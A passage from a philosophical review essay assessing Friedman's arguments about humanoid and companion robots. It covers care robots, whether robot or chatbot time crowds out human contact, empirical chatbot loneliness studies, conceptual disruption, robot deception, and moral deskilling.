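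Friedman and her co-authors think Richardson's objection doesn't fit every user. They mention Davecat, a man who has been with a doll called Sidore for over twenty years and says of another doll that he won't treat her "like a thing". Neil McArthur suggests that a robot might help victims of sexual abuse become comfortable with intimacy again. Davecat's good intentions don't fully answer Richardson, though, because a design could express contempt for women even if some users feel none.

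### Robots as carers

In a care home, the person who gets a robot may not have chosen it. Robert and Linda Sparrow worry that care robots will leave elderly people with less human contact, as do Amanda and Noel Sharkey. The Sharkeys point out that such contact reduces stress and helps prevent cognitive decline. Jennifer Parks adds that residents' autonomy depends partly on their relationships with carers and family. Even someone who rejects ubuntu has these reasons to worry about isolation.

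In another chapter of Loh and Loh's collection, Imke von Maur argues that a robot can't care about anyone, and that a lonely person who is given one may take it as proof that nobody cares about them. But she welcomes machines that lift patients into bed or remind staff about medicines, since these could give human carers more time with their patients. A care home could, however, use the time saved to employ fewer carers.

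Other robots are meant to bring people together. Kaspar, for example, is designed to help autistic children interact with other people. If it works, it gives them skills that may lead to relationships with people. Friedman argues that those relationships, and not the relationship with Kaspar by itself, make the children more fully human.

Her reply preserves the conclusion that robots alone can't make people more fully human, but it also means that time with a robot is sometimes a good way to pursue ubuntu's goal. The team behind Kaspar worries about the opposite result, that children might find the robot more comfortable to be with than people and become less open to other people.

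There is some evidence that AI companions can help in a similar way, though *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) calls it tentative. The paper cites a six-week study in which users became less lonely than a group that received no intervention, and also felt more connected to their university. It also cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions.

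### Does time with a robot come out of time with people?

Friedman's claim about limited time comes from Joanna Bryson, who draws on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. Bryson argues that people have finite time and attention for forming social relationships. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that robots will crowd people out.

In an invented example, a woman spends 20 hours a week with friends and family, then buys a robot and spends 8 hours a week with it. If those 8 hours come out of her time with friends and family, she has 12 left for them, but she still has all 20 if the robot replaces television she would have watched alone.

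The robot might still reduce her contact with people later if it satisfies her wish for company and she stops calling her friends. Danaher similarly worries that owners of sex robots might lose the motivation to go out and meet people. But the robot could also make her more confident, so that she spends more than 20 hours with people. Friedman doesn't say how much human contact a person needs to become fully human, so it is unclear whether 12 hours would be too few.

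### Evidence from chatbots

Recent studies of AI chatbots give some idea of which outcome is more likely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with people (a coefficient of −0.02 in each case). The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, could explain both changes.

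Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day socialised less (−0.05) and were lonelier (0.03). However, Fang and colleagues did not assign how long each participant used it. They adjusted for how much people socialised at the start, but someone whose friends became busy during the month might have turned to the chatbot as a result.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. This is mildly reassuring, but ten minutes a day takes little time away from other people.

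In Guingrich and Graziano's study, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. This fits Friedman's emphasis on anthropomorphism, though a larger impact on the study's measure could be either helpful or harmful.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (standardised coefficient −0.17), as did those who used them more for companionship (−0.14). But Zhang and colleagues measured contact with people only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether the chatbots reduced it or people with little company used chatbots more.

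The best evidence that AI reduces human contact comes from an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group interacted with people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and became less lonely (by 0.10). The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, although it grew over the two weeks.

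These effects are small and self-reported, and participants knew whether they had given up AI. The dropout rate was also higher in the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% in the two-week group. Still, random assignment makes it much less likely that the difference simply reflects lonelier people using more AI.

However, about 84% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people who gave it up asked family members for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. ChatGPT had therefore crowded out some contact with other people, but not in the way Friedman describes, because people can stop asking relatives for recipes without treating ChatGPT as human.

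### Chatbots without bodies

Most of Friedman's argument extends easily to AI companions. If a robot can't be an equal or return a person's care because it has no feelings and lower moral standing, then neither can a chatbot that lacks feelings and standing, even if it is given a face and arms.

The body matters more to her prediction that people will let robots displace human relationships. She thinks this is more likely with humanoids because people bond with them more readily. The four chatbot studies can't test that, since none included a robot. A companion on a phone might take more time away from human relationships than Harmony would, because its user can talk to it almost anywhere.

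## How do humanoid robots change our concepts and our relations?

Anyone who thinks Chuck is settling for an imitation of a relationship assumes that people can tell the imitation from the real thing. *Social Robots and Society*, a 2023 chapter in the ESDiT book, deals with cases where such distinctions are harder to draw. Nyholm led the work, and Friedman was one of nine contributors. Nyholm and colleagues state in a note that Friedman drafted the section on social disruption and contributed to the section on conceptual disruption, which Nyholm drafted. All the contributors approved the final text, so its views belong to them jointly, even where a passage closely resembles Friedman's own papers.

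### Alive or lifelike

Nyholm and colleagues think social robots blur the line between being alive and being lifelike, because people intuitively perceive them as alive in some sense while knowing they aren't. One of their examples is AIBO, a robot dog that could wag its tail and dance, and in later models speak. When Sony announced in 2014 that it would stop updating the older models, some owners took this to mean their pets would die.

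The funerals that owners then held suggest that they were grieving, but not that they had any doubt about what an AIBO was, since people in Japan also hold temple services for worn-out sewing needles.

The philosophers Nick Munn and Dan Weijers raise a similar question about the companion chatbot Replika. They suggest that when users become attached to a chatbot, its company may acquire a new responsibility not to delete it, since some users could see this as "killing" their friend. Much of this responsibility makes sense whether or not Replika is alive. A company that encourages an attachment and profits from it can wrong its users by ending it carelessly, much as a storage firm would wrong a customer by burning her letters. Unlike stored letters, though, a chatbot changes because the company regularly updates it. If an update changes how Replika talks, it is unclear whether the company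 has kept the user's friend or replaced it.

In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, another chapter of the ESDiT book, Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023) suggest that robots cause two kinds of conceptual uncertainty, conflicts and gaps. "Alive" and "lifeless" both seem to apply to a social robot, so existing concepts conflict. There may also be a gap in our concepts of moral status. Someone who thinks an intelligent machine deserves some moral status can compare it to a reflective human or a sentient animal, but it isn't much like either. Hopster and colleagues suggest that philosophers may need new kinds or degrees of moral status.

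How much a robot disrupts these concepts depends on what people thought before. Nyholm and colleagues note that people in South Korea, China and Japan place robots at different points between "tool" and "partner". They cite one interpretation of the Japanese approach, from Naho Kitano, in which a robot is as accountable as its owner for harmony in society. People who already think this way draw a less sharp boundary between persons and things, so a robot disrupts it less.

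### A care robot's bad advice

Nyholm and colleagues, following the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, imagine that a company presents a robot as able to look after an elderly woman, including by telling her what to wear in different weather. One day the robot gives her the wrong advice and she becomes ill. When someone complains, the company points to small print under which people use the robot at their own risk.

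A human carer who made this mistake would owe the woman an explanation and probably an apology, and her family could reasonably resent the carer for offering neither. The robot can't answer for what it did. Nyholm and colleagues worry that companies are putting robots into roles, such as carer or companion, where people have justified expectations that a robot can't meet. They see a dilemma between rethinking moral responsibility so that it covers machines and limiting the roles robots may take on.

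However, a court could also hold the company to the standard of care it advertised and disregard the small print. The woman would then get compensation under the ordinary concept of responsibility. Her family would have only the company to resent, but people can resent companies. The example is therefore a better argument for stopping companies from disclaiming responsibility than for extending responsibility to robots.

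Dina Babushkina, one of the contributors to the chapter, describes how the concept of respect itself might change. As robots take a larger part in people's lives, people will increasingly demand that robots be respectful. But a robot can offer only polite behaviour, so people may come to equate respect with politeness and lose the underlying attitude of valuing another person.

### Do social robots deceive people?

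Robert and Linda Sparrow object to robots that give the illusion of caring, because they think people have a duty to see the world as it is. Aimee van Wynsberghe objects specifically to robots that seem to return favours. Roboticists have a reason to build such robots, since people enjoy interacting with computer programs that reciprocate. But van Wynsberghe argues that a robot's apparent reciprocity serves only to make people accept it, so the relationship is based on deception.

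Nyholm and colleagues report several replies. Nobody blames an animal for camouflage, though it is a kind of deception. Baby dolls can help people with dementia remember a time when they cared for children. Children also grow up with cuddly toys and Disney characters, which adults think of as make-believe.

The comparison with camouflage is not very convincing, because a robotics company has duties that a moth lacks. Make-believe is a good description of an adult who knows what Harmony is and enjoys pretending, since he can stop whenever he likes, but a poor one of someone who cannot tell a doll from a baby because of dementia. Ans Tummers-Heemels and colleagues, who write about technology in dementia care, would allow this kind of deception only "sparingly, and with integrity and restraint".

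Danaher thinks a robot that seems to have a capacity it lacks, such as affection, isn't necessarily a concern, but a robot that hides a capacity it has is a serious one. For example, a robot might turn its head away while it continues to record. He is probably right that hidden capacities are more dangerous, but faked affection can also do harm if a company uses it to sell things. A lonely man might keep paying for a subscription because he doesn't want to hurt his robot's feelings.

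Bryson would avoid many of these problems by having people build only robots that serve as tools and to which no one could have obligations. Nyholm and colleagues think this would restrict research too much, but they also want developers to proceed carefully. They call for research that involves several disciplines and future users, and suggest warning systems so that people know what each robot can and can't do.

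Such warnings might correct false beliefs. Critics have accused Hanson Robotics, for example, of presenting Sophia's AI as much more advanced than it is. But warnings would probably do less about attachment, since AIBO owners became attached to their robots even though they knew they were machines.

### How technologies shape experience

In *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman argues that the debate about how to classify robots, though worthwhile, leaves out much of how they affect people. She starts from post-phenomenology, a philosophical approach that studies how technologies shape people's relations with the world. Its supporters see technologies as mediators of experience, not merely as instruments. A wristwatch, for example, changes how its wearer experiences time. The wearer may experience the end of an afternoon as twenty minutes until a train, while someone without a watch would only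 notice that it was getting dark. Glasses become part of how people perceive things, so wearers look through them without paying attention to them.

A humanoid robot differs from both because people look at it and talk to it. Friedman claims that relating to it as if it were human can also change how people relate to technology, to each other and to themselves. Post-phenomenology gives her a reason to look for such changes, but whether they will happen is an empirical question.

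### Relations with technology

People have traditionally regarded technologies as tools for achieving human ends. Friedman quotes J. Storrs Hall's remark that "we have never considered ourselves to have moral duties to our machines". But people perceive humanoid robots as more than tools, though less than human, and often feel they should treat the robots well. She thinks a technology could therefore be an end in itself, something people ought to treat well for its own sake. If the law changed as a result, it might regulate how people treat technologies in general.

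She claims only that this is possible, and she still thinks today's robots aren't real moral patients. But she gives little reason to expect a change that extends beyond robots. A man who feels sorry for Sophia can keep treating his dishwasher as he did before. Laws against cruelty to animals haven't made people more considerate towards plants, and laws protecting humanoids might have as little effect on how people treat other machines.

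### Relations with other people

Friedman repeats her concern about crowding out and adds that robots may change what people want from a relationship. Levy thinks robots could be ideal partners because customers could choose their appearance and behaviour. The sex robot Roxxxy already has different "personality" settings. Friedman asks whether people who get used to such partners will come to see a relationship as a way to satisfy their preferences. They might then have less interest in other people, who can't satisfy every preference.

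Dylan Evans doubts that a perfectly faithful robot would make a satisfactory partner, because people want someone who is free to leave and chooses to stay. If he is right, robots may threaten human relationships less than Levy's description suggests, though some people would presumably still settle for a robot partner.

Friedman also worries about what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. Vallor compares these skills to shoemaking and gardening, which people learn by repetition and can lose when technology changes how they live. Friedman's example is patience, which people learn by putting up with each other's faults. A robot that serves its owner's every need gives the owner no such practice. John Sullins similarly suggests that people may become less tolerant of partners who aren't programmed to please them.

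This is among the more plausible of Friedman's predictions because it doesn't depend on any view about what robots are, though it does depend on how much time people spend with them and what else they do. A woman who spends her evenings with an agreeable robot may still get plenty of practice at patience with her children and colleagues. A company could also design a robot that sometimes disagrees or refuses, though it might sell fewer of them. The argument also applies to AI companions, since a chatbot that never makes demands gives its user no more practice than Harmony does.

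Friedman points to *otaku* in Japan, people who immerse themselves in fantasy worlds, as evidence that something like this is already happening. She writes that many of the men have become less interested in human partners because they can have a "virtual girlfriend" instead. Her source is a 2013 BBC magazine article by Anita Rani. The section she first drafted for the 2023 chapter cites the same article. She also mentions Akihiko Kondo, who married a holographic character in 2018, citing a newspaper article.

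Press reports like these can show that such attachments exist, but they are poor evidence of how common the attachments are or what causes them. The passage that Friedman quotes from Rani describes people who grew up during 20 years of economic stagnation, which might explain why some of the men aren't looking for partners. The examples also involve software and a hologram, not humanoid robots, so they are more relevant to AI companions.

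### Relations with oneself

According to Friedman, once robots also look and behave like humans, people will search for something else that makes them special. Aristotle thought humans were political animals, but the robot Sophia has honorary citizenship and has appeared at a UN meeting and the Munich Security Conference. Since most people would still deny that Sophia is human, they may look for a further difference, such as the capacity for morality. Researchers in machine ethics are trying to build machines that make moral decisions, so people might have to give up that distinction too.

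Sophia does little to challenge Aristotle, since a robot can appear at a conference without taking part in politics. It is also unclear how much a humanlike body contributes to this search. A chatbot that reasons well seems a greater challenge than a robot with an expressive face to the belief that only humans can reason. People who stop believing that humans are unique can still think that every human life matters.

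Friedman thinks humanoids might also lead people to see themselves as machines. She traces this view to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, and notes that many people now compare the brain to a computer. But a humanoid copies the human body as well as the mind. David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro both say they build humanoids partly to understand what makes us human. Friedman worries that people will apply what they learn about the robots to themselves, which the researcher Henrik Sætra calls "robotomorphy". As a precedent, she cites Sætra's example of scientists who applied findings about rats to humans, which critics thought had produced a warped idea of human nature.

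The precedent suggests that researchers who use robots as models of people could make this mistake. It is less clear that a care home resident who chats with a robot would make it too. Because the mechanical view is so old, it would also be hard to tell how much humanoids had added to it. Asking people how they think of human nature before and after several months with a humanoid would give some indication.

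### Do these changes lie beyond conceptual disruption?

Friedman presents the three changes as going beyond conceptual disruption, but most of them involve concepts. She asks whether the concept of a meaningful relationship might become more superficial, and the search for what makes humans special is a search for what "human" means. Whether a robot could be an end in itself is close to the familiar question of whether it could be a moral patient. Crowding out and the loss of patience more plausibly go beyond conceptual disruption, since a man can become less patient with his wife without changing what he means by "marriage".

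Hillenbrink and Löhr, in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, argue that when technologies disrupt familiar ideas, they also push people to rethink their norms and values. On this view, the changes in norms that Friedman describes could partly result from conceptual disruption. Within the programme, Hopster's *What are socially disruptive technologies?* had already included social relations and institutions, as well as concepts, among the things technologies can disrupt. Friedman adds an account of how humanoids in particular might do this.

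Guido Löhr, who contributed to both 2023 chapters, has also asked whether technologies change our concepts or only our *conceptions* of them. A conception is a particular interpretation of a concept. John Rawls's "justice as fairness", for example, is one conception of justice, and people who reject it can still argue with Rawls about what justice is. Hopster and colleagues use this distinction in a section that Löhr first drafted. They suggest that social media has led to several new conceptions of the democratic public sphere, but that the concept may still be adequate.

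Suppose a man with a customised robot says relationships are about getting what you want, and his sister replies that he has misunderstood what a relationship is. They seem to be disagreeing about the same thing, so they probably share a concept but have different conceptions of it. If that is the sort of change humanoids cause, it is less drastic than Friedman suggests, because people can still use the older conception to criticise the newer one.

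As Hopster and colleagues point out, people have disputed what it means to be human throughout intellectual history, so there is no settled concept of "human" for robots to overturn. Robots may still make the dispute more urgent.

### Is there still time to act?

Friedman doesn't decide whether the changes would be good or bad overall. She quotes Kate Darling, who sees people's feelings for robots as a sign of kindness, but Friedman also thinks crowding out could be harmful. She leaves the question of whether the value of humanoids justifies the risks for future research.

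In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) argue that ethicists should consider the challenges of living through a disruption as well as its eventual outcome. For example, care home residents might suffer if homes cut staff before humanoid care robots were good enough, even if the robots eventually became excellent.

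Friedman thinks there is still time to prevent bad effects because humanoids are "fairly rudimentary" and not yet entrenched. Her sources for this, Nyholm's 2020 book and a 2022 article about Tesla's humanoid robot, were already several years old when her paper came out.

Humanoids have since become much better at physical work. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2, a family of AI models for controlling robots. It could control a humanoid's whole body, whereas DeepMind's earlier models had controlled only the upper body, for tasks at a table. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, DeepMind's own figures showed that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. In November, Parada (2026) announced a more dexterous and reliable successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

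Humanoids are therefore less rudimentary as workers than they were, but Friedman is concerned with how human they seem. A robot can tidy a room without an expressive face, and people can become attached to Sophia whether or not it can tidy anything. Friedman confuses these two kinds of progress when she uses the article about Tesla's robot, since Elon Musk presented that robot as a factory worker. Its limitations in 2022 were weak evidence of how convincing a robot companion could be, and DeepMind's progress in 2026 doesn't show that convincing companions have arrived.

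Physical skill could still bring them closer. Families may want a robot that can tidy a house or help someone get dressed, and a company could then add a face and a voice. Nyholm and colleagues expected social robotics to converge with AI that produces language, which would probably make such a robot better company.

Friedman's case for acting early may be more urgent for AI companions than for humanoid robots. Companies can sell a chatbot without solving any problems of movement or balance, and many people already use chatbots for companionship.
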